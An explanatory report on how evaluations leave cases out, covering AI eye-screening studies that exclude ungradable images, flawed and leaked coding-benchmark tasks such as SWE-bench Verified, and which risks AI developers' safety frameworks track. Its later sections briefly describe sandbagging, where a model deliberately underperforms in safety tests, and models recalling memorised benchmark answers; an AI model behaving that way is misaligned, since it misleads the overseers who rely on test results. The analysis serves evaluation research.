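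The published sensitivity of 97.0% for severe disease covers only gradable images. The clinics referred everyone with an ungradable eye, so the software did not falsely reassure those patients. But ungradable images accounted for a large share of the work. The software rejected 947 images and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674. Brant and colleagues say Google set the quality threshold to favour accurate diagnosis, and that each institution could in principle choose its own.

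Other studies drop different cases:

- In Liberia, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) used only images that human graders had put in the best of three quality classes.
- In Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading* (2025) lost 25 of its 153 participants because the software could not analyse pictures from their hospital's wide-field camera.
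- *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026) removed images that its senior ophthalmologist could not label, including 47 borderline cases of diabetic retinopathy.

Excluding scans without an agreed diagnosis is hard to avoid, since nobody can mark an answer right or wrong without a reference. AI benchmark builders have the same problem with questions whose answers experts dispute. But software is most likely to err on these borderline cases, so testing it only on the remaining images probably overstates its accuracy.

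Excluding unreadable images sometimes hardly matters. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) dropped only four of 1,996 images, all because of cataracts. Readers can judge the effect only if a study reports how many images it excluded, and many do not. Guedes Guedes, Saavedra Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the EyeArt Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Retinopathy*, pooled studies of another widely used system. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that they found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%, but also inconsistent reporting and handling of ungradable images. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound* (2025) found similar problems outside eye care. The 27 studies it reviewed often described their exclusion criteria poorly, and only 18 gave complete counts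 of right and wrong results.

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD, a 2015 checklist for researchers that already included explaining how they handled indeterminate results. It has 40 items, including 14 new ones for AI and four revised ones, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline. One of the revised items covers the test's intended use.

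STARD-AI specifies what researchers should report but not how they should count patients whose scans are ungradable. A study can comply by stating that it excluded all of these patients, and its headline figure will be as favourable as before, though a careful reader could at least recalculate it with those patients included. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) warns that the checklist's length may discourage people from using it, and that its effect depends on researchers, journals and regulators adopting it.

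### Patients whom the label rules out

A device's intended use excludes some patients before any scan is taken. IDx-DR is for adults with diagnosed diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and it is intended for pictures from only one model of camera. Its trial took people aged 22 and over. It excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had had retinal surgery, laser treatment of the retina or injections into the eye. According to Innolitics, a competing system from AEYE Health, which the FDA cleared in 2022, is also for patients without symptoms. In breast screening, some AI products exclude women with implants, which can hide tissue on a mammogram.

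Most of these limits are reasonable for a screening test. A person with blurred vision needs an eye doctor whatever the software reports, and someone who has had laser treatment should already have one. Laser scars also change how the retina looks, so including those patients would make the results harder to interpret. Patients come to harm if a clinic ignores the limits, or if those excluded have no specialist to go to.

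The label also excludes other diseases. IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma, and in its trial it did not flag six of the 11 people with an optic nerve feature associated with the disease. In Denmark, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) sent 183 patients for a conventional eye examination after AI screening (*The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*). The examination found something other than retinopathy in 96 of them, including cataracts and possible early signs of glaucoma. Some of these findings were minor, but a patient who stopped having conventional examinations after a clear AI result would lose the chance to have them noticed.

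### When is it safer to reject an image?

The software in the Danish study could return a result of insufficient quality but never did, although human specialists judged 18.6% of the images ungradable. Of the 336 images analyzed, 19 came from eyes with retinopathy, and the software detected 14 of those, a sensitivity of 73.7%. With the ungradable images excluded, it detected 12 of 15, or 80.0%.

Four of the poor images came from eyes with retinopathy, and the software missed two of them. If it had rejected all 62 poor images in the analysis and the clinics had referred those eyes, they would have caught both cases but also referred 56 more healthy eyes. With so few cases of disease, the true trade-off could be quite different, but this example explains why manufacturers and clinics might choose different thresholds. The Danish clinics did not use drops to widen the pupil. Using drops or taking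 a second photograph would probably produce readable images of many such eyes for less than the cost of a referral.

Software can also fail to recognise unreadable images. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders in India could not read 50 of 686 eyes, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts. The software gave a result for 46 of the 50. A "no disease" result for such an eye is worse than no result, because the patient has no reason to come back.

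Diagnostic software may be right to reject a scan even when the rejection annoys staff. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Google's software and Thai graders disagreed about whether some images were readable. Independent experts reviewed a sample of those images and agreed with the software 71% of the time.

Whether rejecting unreadable images finds more disease than accepting them depends on what share of the people with both unreadable images and disease then get a proper examination. If everyone with a positive result also gets one, then by the earlier formula for the overall success rate, the whole process matches the published sensitivity only when that share equals the sensitivity. In the example at the start, 89% of these people would have to see a specialist for the published 88.9% to hold. If only half did, the overall figure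 would be 85%. When software accepts poor images, the share is replaced by the software's sensitivity on those images, which was two out of four in Denmark. If that very small sample is representative, rejecting poor images would find more disease as long as more than half of the affected patients got their examination.

Accuracy studies end when the software returns its result, so they rarely measure whether patients attend a referral appointment. In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues searched for studies that compared referral uptake after AI screening and after standard care, and they describe the effect of AI on uptake as uncertain. Patients with unreadable images may be less likely to attend than patients with a positive result, because nobody has told them that anything is wrong.

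## How do AI benchmark builders tell a broken item from a hard one?

A benchmark item is a question, image or task, together with the rule for grading it. A hard item has a correct answer that a skilled person could find from the information given. A broken item has no such answer, or its grading rule rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Systems fail both kinds, so builders can't tell them apart by failures alone.

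### Objects too small or hidden to score

PASCAL VOC was an annual contest, first held in 2005, in which programs had to find cars, cows, chairs and other objects in ordinary photographs. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that an organiser marked some objects "difficult" because they were tiny, blurred, badly lit or mostly hidden, or because a viewer could recognise them only from their surroundings. For example, an animal in a distant field might be a cow or a sheep. A program was not penalised for either missing or finding a difficult object. In the 2007 test images, about a fifth of the labelled objects were marked difficult.

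The organisers wanted to keep nearly unrecognisable objects from contaminating the results. They left the labels in the data so that researchers could use them once programs improved. Jefferson (2022) used them for the US Army in *Baseline Assessment of Object Detection Models on Partially Occluded Objects*. Three detection programs scored between 55% and 79% under the contest's rules. On difficult objects alone, their scores averaged between 1% and 7% across the 20 object types.

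The real gap is probably smaller. Jefferson seems to have counted correctly detected ordinary objects as errors when scoring the difficult ones. If so, and if one object in five is difficult, even a program that found everything would score only about 20% on the difficult objects. One program's results for bicycles also suggest this error, since the program scored 87% overall but only 40% on partly hidden bicycles and 55% on fully visible ones.

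KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car in Germany, defines its three difficulty levels by measurements instead of an organiser's judgement. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* lists the limits for each level. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, in *Pedestrian Detection* (2011), set a similar limit for video that Caltech researchers filmed from a car in Los Angeles, and called the pedestrians within it the "reasonable" subset. The last column below is a rough calculation from the cameras' focal lengths.

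| Category | Minimum height in the image | Visibility | Distance at which a 1.8 m adult becomes too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI easy | 40 pixels | fully visible | 32 m |
| KITTI moderate | 25 pixels | at most partly hidden | 52 m |
| KITTI hard | 25 pixels | may be difficult to see | 52 m |
| Caltech "reasonable" | 50 pixels | at most 35% hidden | 36 m |

KITTI also allows at most 15%, 30% or 50% of an object to lie outside the picture, depending on the difficulty level. It does not count detections as false alarms if they fall in areas marked "don't care" or are below the minimum size. A program could therefore discard everything under 25 pixels tall with practically no effect on its ranking.

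Suppose a video shows 100 pedestrians, of whom 60 are in the reasonable subset. One program finds 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. A second program also finds 54 of the 60, plus 30 of the other 40. Both have an official miss rate of 10%, but the first misses 46 of the 100 pedestrians and the second misses 16.

The smallest pedestrians are mostly the furthest away, and a slow car has time to detect them later, but a fast car does not. At 48 metres, the braking distance from 100 km/h, an adult is about 37 pixels tall in the Caltech video, which is too small to be included in the subset. A program could therefore miss every adult at the distance where the car has to brake and still get a perfect score. A child 1.1 metres tall is excluded beyond just 22 metres.

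Some limit on difficulty is reasonable, because people cannot reliably label a smudge. In KITTI's hard category, people did not recognise about 2% of the labelled objects, so even an excellent program might find only 98%. For that reason, cvlibs ranks programs by their moderate results and gives the hard results only for reference. But information about badly hidden pedestrians is useful enough to justify accepting a 2% error in the labels, and a footnote could have explained the error.

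Dollár and colleagues reported results outside their reasonable subset. They tested 16 detection programs and called performance "disappointing" for small and partly hidden pedestrians. They had kept the labels, so anyone could see what the main score left out.

### Sentences on which people disagree

Language benchmark builders have to deal with ambiguity. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Samuel Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, each item is a pair of sentences, and the system has to decide whether the first makes the second definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. If the first is "A man holds a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A man is giving a concert", some people will answer "definitely true" and others "possibly true".

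Five people labelled each pair in the test set, and the correct answer is the one at least three of them chose. If no answer got three votes, the pair has no correct answer and researchers leave it out. This happened to 176 of the 10,000 test pairs. Excluding this 1.8% of pairs can change a score by at most 1.8 percentage points, by the earlier formula for the overall success rate.

SNLI's rule discarded few good items, but it also left many ambiguous pairs in the test. Suppose half of all people would label a pair "possibly", 40% "true" and 10% "false". Five labels lack a majority only if they split two, two and one, which would happen for 17% of such pairs. The other 83% would stay in the test, where a system loses a point for an answer that many people would have given.

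### How OpenAI filtered a coding benchmark

OpenAI took a much stricter approach to SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from 2023. Each task is a real bug report or request from one of 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The AI system gets the report and the project's code, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The project's programmers wrote most of these tests for their own solution.

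OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a broken task in which a user reported that a function ignored one of its settings. A system that made the setting work would fail, because the hidden test required the function to display a warning that the setting was out of date, worded exactly as the programmers had agreed in a discussion the AI could not see.

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act autonomously in dangerous ways, so a broken task could make a model look safer than it was. It worked with the benchmark's creators to filter the tasks:

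1. It recruited 93 developers with Python experience and trained them on tasks that its own engineers had already labelled.
2. Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. They rated the vagueness of the description and the unfairness of the tests from 0 to 3, and could report any other major problem. They also estimated how long a programmer would need for the task.
3. OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings. A single rating of 2 or 3, or one report of another major problem, was enough to remove a task.
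4. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take over an hour, and chose the rest at random to make 500.

The developers found 38.3% of the tasks too vague and 61.1% unfairly tested. At most 68.3% had one or both of these problems, so at least 31% had both.

### How many good tasks does a strict filter remove?

If each of the three reviewers wrongly objects to a sound task with probability f, and they judge independently, all three accept it with probability (1 − f)³. When f is 10%, the filter removes 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of sound tasks. Reviewers may well make more mistakes on difficult tasks, because a description that is clear to an expert can look vague to someone new to the code. If f is 20% for difficult tasks, the filter removes 49% of the sound ones.

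A more lenient rule would keep more sound tasks but also more broken ones. The last column assumes that each reviewer notices a real flaw 60% of the time:

| Objections needed to remove a task | Sound tasks removed (10% false flags) | Sound tasks removed (20% false flags) | Broken tasks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 49% | 94% |
| Two of three | 3% | 10% | 65% |
| All three | 0.1% | 0.8% | 22% |

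Suppose a benchmark has 900 ordinary tasks and 100 difficult ones, all sound, with false-flag rates of 10% for the ordinary tasks and 20% for the difficult ones. The strict filter leaves 656 ordinary and 51 difficult tasks, which unintentionally lowers the difficult share from 10% to 7%.

OpenAI admitted that its filter was probably overzealous, and its results allow a rough estimate of how many solvable tasks the filter removed. With the best publicly available software around it, GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the filtered one. Of every 100 original tasks, about 32 survived the filter, and GPT-4o solved 10 or 11 of those. The other five or six it solved must have been among the 68 removed.

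The filter removed about a third of the tasks that GPT-4o could solve, which is what a false-flag rate of 13% would produce. A few of those tasks may have had tests that accepted bad solutions, but most were presumably solvable. This estimate does not cover sound tasks that were too difficult for GPT-4o.

### Were the removed tasks impossible or just difficult?

Removing difficult tasks also raises scores, so OpenAI used the developers' estimates of how long each task would take to compare the original and filtered benchmarks at each level of difficulty. If the filter had only increased the share of easy tasks, the success rate within a level, such as tasks under 15 minutes, would have stayed the same. Success rates rose within the difficulty levels, as expected if the filter removed impossible tasks from each one.

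That is reasonable evidence for the easier tasks, where OpenAI found the clearest effect and had the most data. But tasks within one level still vary in difficulty. If some take 20 minutes and others take 50, removing mostly the longer ones would raise the success rate for that level too.

The check is much weaker for tasks longer than an hour, because only 45 remained. If a system solves 10% of 45 tasks, its underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 22%. A real improvement from 5% to 10% would be very hard to detect.

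The filter also removed a larger share of the tasks estimated to take over an hour. Only 12% of these 377 tasks, which made up about 22% of the 1,699, survived, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Longer tasks may really be broken more often, since a long job gives the person describing it more chances to leave something out. Reviewers may also have wrongly objected to more of them. To find out which, OpenAI could have asked the projects' own programmers to review a sample of the long tasks it had removed.

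### What the 2026 audit found

The filtered set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of progress in AI programming. Its maintainers say on the SWE-bench website that reviewers checked that the descriptions were clear, the tests correct and the tasks solvable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives an earlier estimate on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors.

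By early 2026, the top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

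They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of solving the problem. One test used a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so a correct solution with a different function name failed. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention. One description reported a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs. Another 5.1% had other problems.

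That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole set, that got past three reviewers, any one of whom could have removed a task. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model, at 80.9%, would have solved nearly every solvable task.

But models passed some of the flawed tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

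OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce parts of some original descriptions or solutions. Gemini gave the text and solution of one task in detail when the prompt contained little more than the task's ID. The tasks and solutions had been public for years, and the models had evidently seen some of them in training.

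A task that cannot be solved from its description is useless for measuring skill, but it can reveal a leaked solution. If a model gives the correct function name when the description offers no way to work it out, it has probably seen the answer. A builder could keep a few such tasks, leave them out of the score and use them to check for memorised solutions.

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. This helped it find tests that reject correct work, but it was likely to miss tests that accept bad work, because a model passes those. The 16% is therefore a minimum for the share of broken tasks.

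Some developers also leave out tasks for technical reasons. Epoch AI drops 16 that do not run reliably on its computers. It reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks could solve between 72% and 76% of all 500. The real effect is probably smaller, since at least one system had solved 11 of the 16 tasks Epoch drops.

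### Flawed and hard tasks collect at the top

As models improve, they solve the ordinary tasks first, so a growing share of their failures comes from the hardest tasks and the broken ones. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, they would make up a quarter of the failures for a model that scored 33.2%, but 86% for one that scored 80.9%. Flaws that hardly mattered in 2024 can therefore largely determine how the best models compare two years later.

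Keeping the flawed tasks understates how good models are and rewards those that remember the answers. Cutting every task that models fail would be just as misleading. Removing all 138 audited tasks would also remove the 56 in which the engineers found no serious flaw, and those 56 are probably the best tasks for comparing strong models. Strong models solve nearly all of the other 362 tasks, so those would show little difference between them.

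Removing only the 82 flawed tasks is better, but the comparison between the best models would then depend largely on 56 tasks. If a model solved half of those, its success rate on them would have a typical error of nearly 7 percentage points from random variation alone.

Builders can also repair a broken task. If the description had mentioned the name "get_annotation", the task would have been fair and the programming just as difficult. Repair takes longer than deletion, and someone has to check that the new description does not give away the solution, but repair keeps difficult tasks that a filter would remove.

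### The first replacement had flaws too

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

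An automated check picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 to be broken. Neither figure includes broken tasks that the automated check missed.

If models could not pass any broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. In other broken tasks, models may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements, although OpenAI had found less memorisation in this benchmark than in SWE-bench Verified.

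*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. One task required that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supplied one. A random sample can reveal this kind of flaw because it includes tasks that models pass.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, counted attempts instead of tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that Datacurve had an AI model judge solutions to 30 tasks from each benchmark. According to that model, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while DeepSWE's tests rejected 1.1% and accepted 0.3%. Datacurve has an obvious interest in the result, and its AI judge can be wrong.

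Errors of this size would bring different models' scores closer together. If a model really solves a share t of the tasks, its measured score is

0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

A model that solves 80% would score 62.5%, and one that solves 60% would score 49%, so a real difference of 20 points would shrink to 13.5. But the rates cannot be the same for every model and task, because even a perfect model would then score only 76%, and the best model scored 80.3%.

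### Would a maintainer accept the change?

In real software projects, a maintainer decides which changes go in, and may reject code that passes the tests because it is hard to read or does not fit the rest of the program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and they would have rejected many of them (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three projects supply 95 of its 500 tasks.

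FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, judges a solution by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The maintainers divided their requirements into "blockers", which a change must meet to be accepted, and less important points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

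Each author also had to try to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, which would show that the grading was too lenient. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the official one. If that solution failed, the grading was too strict. This is a more direct check than asking reviewers whether a test looks fair, because it produces a solution that the grading handles wrongly. An AI tool can also adapt a test to the solution when the test depends on details such as function names.

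Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark. In 80% of its tasks, the official solution differs from the one the project adopted, often because reviewers had found subtle mistakes in the original. One automated check found a security flaw in a project's own code. The best model in Cognition's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

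FrontierCode also treats unstated requirements differently. In OpenAI's audits, a test for something the description did not mention was usually a flaw. FrontierCode deliberately omits some requirements because a good programmer should work them out. For example, if a user reports a bug and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the system has to fix both.

The two positions are compatible if the test is whether a careful programmer could infer the requirement from the description and the existing code. Such a programmer could find the second copy of a bug by looking through the code, but could not infer the name "get_annotation". OpenAI applied much the same test to SWE-bench Pro, which is why it gave its investigating agents access to each project's code.

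Some cases are still a matter of opinion. One FrontierCode task asks for a new function that prints warnings, and asks that the program use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest the old way. The output was identical, but the change failed a blocker. Lu and colleagues argue that the code would go wrong if someone later changed where the function sends its output. That is a fair criticism, but another maintainer might have accepted the change and asked for a small correction.

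Scoring zero for any failed blocker also makes small grading errors add up, just as three reviewers' errors did in OpenAI's filter. If a task had ten blockers and each wrongly failed a hypothetical 2% of good solutions, independently of the others, 18% of good solutions would score zero. Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers, which would raise that figure to 25% at the same error rate. A builder who adds requirements therefore has to make each one more reliable to keep the overall error the same.

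Lu and colleagues report that Cognition's benchmark has 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models do not learn the answers in training. Cognition also sells a coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates an earlier version of the benchmark "Not enough info". SWE-bench Verified was open enough for others to find its flaws, but that openness also let its answers leak.

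An outside audit under a confidentiality agreement would avoid most of this conflict. The auditors would need to choose the tasks at random and examine passing solutions as well as failures. If they found no broken tasks in a sample of just 30, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all the tasks were broken.

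## Which risks do AI safety evaluations leave out?

Deleting a difficult question from a benchmark changes one score slightly. An AI developer can exclude far more by deciding not to track some kind of harm, which leaves that harm untested. Even for the harms it tracks, someone has to choose which situations to test.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) determines which dangerous abilities OpenAI tests for before it releases a model, and which safeguards it then needs. OpenAI tracks an ability if the risk from it meets five criteria:

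1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools that existed before advanced AI (OpenAI suggests 2021 as the baseline).
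5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to undo it.

Three areas qualified in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has a "High" threshold, which generally requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" threshold, which also requires them during development.

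The second criterion resembles NHTSA's requirement for an objective test, and it too can exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to test. But NHTSA judges carmakers' products and asks the public for comments first, while OpenAI applies its criteria to its own models. A group of OpenAI leaders approves the description of how each harm could happen. Top management, overseen by a board committee, can reject that group's advice on safeguards.

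In 2025, OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of tracked risks. It explained that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This secrecy hinders test writers as well as weapon builders. OpenAI added that a builder would also need fissile material and special equipment.

These weapons became one of five "Research Categories", for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests but sets no capability thresholds. Another is sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use, for example by deliberately doing badly.

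### What happened to persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. A model would reach the Critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI had tests for this ability and in 2024 rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness a borderline medium risk.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped the persuasion category. OpenAI explained that persuasion does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the measures the company would rely on instead, including investigations of influence operations and limits on using its products for political campaigning. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation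 and disinformation a critical risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become a Research Category. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. That seems right, because people deciding how to respond would want to know how persuasive the models are. OpenAI said it would keep studying persuasion, but a bad result outside the framework does not trigger any required safeguard.

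The criteria on speed and severity exclude persuasion more clearly than the one on measurability. A campaign to change people's minds can take months, and the damage to an election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. Measurability was probably not the main obstacle, since OpenAI already had tests for it.

Other developers chose different scopes. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 policy because the company thought it was not yet well enough understood. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped its own. In the same update, Google DeepMind (2025) also narrowed its definitions to the threats it thought needed the strictest controls.

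### The European list and OpenAI's rules in 2026

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers a wider range of risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies that sign the code must look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes. Every signatory must also assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

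The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, "and not AI systems", so it places no duties on a firm that only builds a product on someone else's model. Each signatory also writes its own safety framework to keep the risks from its models acceptable, under the commitment reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's response to the code and to a California law. It brings manipulation back, at least in name:

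| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | EU code, July 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | tracked | named | three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | research only | named | named, but no tier describes them |
| Cyberattacks | tracked | named | three risk tiers |
| Loss of control | self-improvement tracked, the rest research only | named | three risk tiers, mostly "exploratory" |
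| Manipulation | left out | named | named, but no tiers |

A tier describes what a model can do at a given level of risk, so tests have no standard to measure against in a category without tiers. OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The 2026 document also sets a much lower bar for severity, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

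OpenAI continued to use its older framework for its biggest decisions after announcing in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks to a model for the first time.

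### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make non-novel weapons, and its higher threshold concerns novel weapons. OpenAI draws nearly the same distinction. A model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole process without human involvement.

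Under OpenAI's wording, a model that greatly speeds up an expert's work on a known weapon meets neither threshold unless it also helps novices or can do all the work itself. The "net new" criterion explains this gap, because such an expert could have made the weapon in 2021. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it assumes that time and effort do not hold back experts who could already build a weapon.

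### Why slow and diffuse harms drop out

A threshold needs a measure so that a developer can tell when a model has crossed it. A rule against releasing a model that is "too manipulative" would stop every release or none, depending on who interpreted it. An agreed test also makes it harder for a company to change its mind when a release date approaches.

Some harms affect too small a share of users for a pre-release test to detect. Suppose a service has a billion users, and using it gravely injures one extra person in every 100,000 each year. That is 10,000 people a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If 10 in every 100,000 would have suffered such an injury anyway, a trial would need about 16 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 11 at the usual level of statistical significance.

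OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring after release, when the number of users is large enough. OpenAI could also measure an intermediate effect, such as how far one conversation shifts people's opinions, with a few thousand volunteers. But it would be hard to decide how large a shift is dangerous, since nobody knows how many small shifts it takes to cause a severe harm.

The fifth criterion also has a rationale, since a slow harm leaves time to notice and respond. But that time helps only if someone is watching and can tell that the AI caused the harm. If a billion people became slightly worse at judging evidence over ten years, there would be no unaffected group to compare them with.

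When a safety protocol tracks a risk, uncertainty about whether a model poses that risk is a reason for caution. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it treated this as a reason for caution before it had confirmed them. Uncertainty about an untracked risk doesn't have this effect, because the protocol sets no threshold for that risk. Developers can therefore be less cautious about a poorly understood risk than about one they understand well.

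### When leaving out hard tasks is cautious

Some tests measure what a model can do, and others measure how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. Leaving out hard cases has opposite effects on the two. A model looks more dangerous than it is if a test of hacking ability contains only easy targets, which is an error on the safe side, but it looks safer than it is if a test of safeguards contains only easy attacks.

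METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", tests ability. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The first version, in 2025, used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score nearly all of them, so METR can run them on each new model and compare the results.

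To examine what this selection leaves out, METR scored its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as other people acting at the same time, irreversible mistakes, and unstated goals. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of similar length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

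In another METR study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to merge without further work. The model is old now, but METR later found the same kind of gap between passing tests and being ready to merge when it reviewed SWE-bench Verified solutions.

These exclusions are a problem for measuring how useful a model is, but they matter less for judging whether it is dangerous, since a model that fails a tidy exercise will usually fail against a real, defended network. But an attacker can have advantages that the test lacks, such as unlimited attempts or an expert who helps with the one step the model cannot do. OpenAI tries to allow for this by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse, at the highest settings and with the best available tools. It still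 regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model.

### One prompt, one answer

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests the behaviour of AI systems across 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, weapons of mass destruction, hate, defamation, privacy, and specialised advice on subjects such as health. In each test, the system gives one answer to one written prompt, and other AI models grade the answer. MLCommons keeps 12,000 prompts secret for official tests and provides another 12,000 for practice. The first version, released in December 2024, was in English. MLCommons later added French and began work on Chinese and Hindi.

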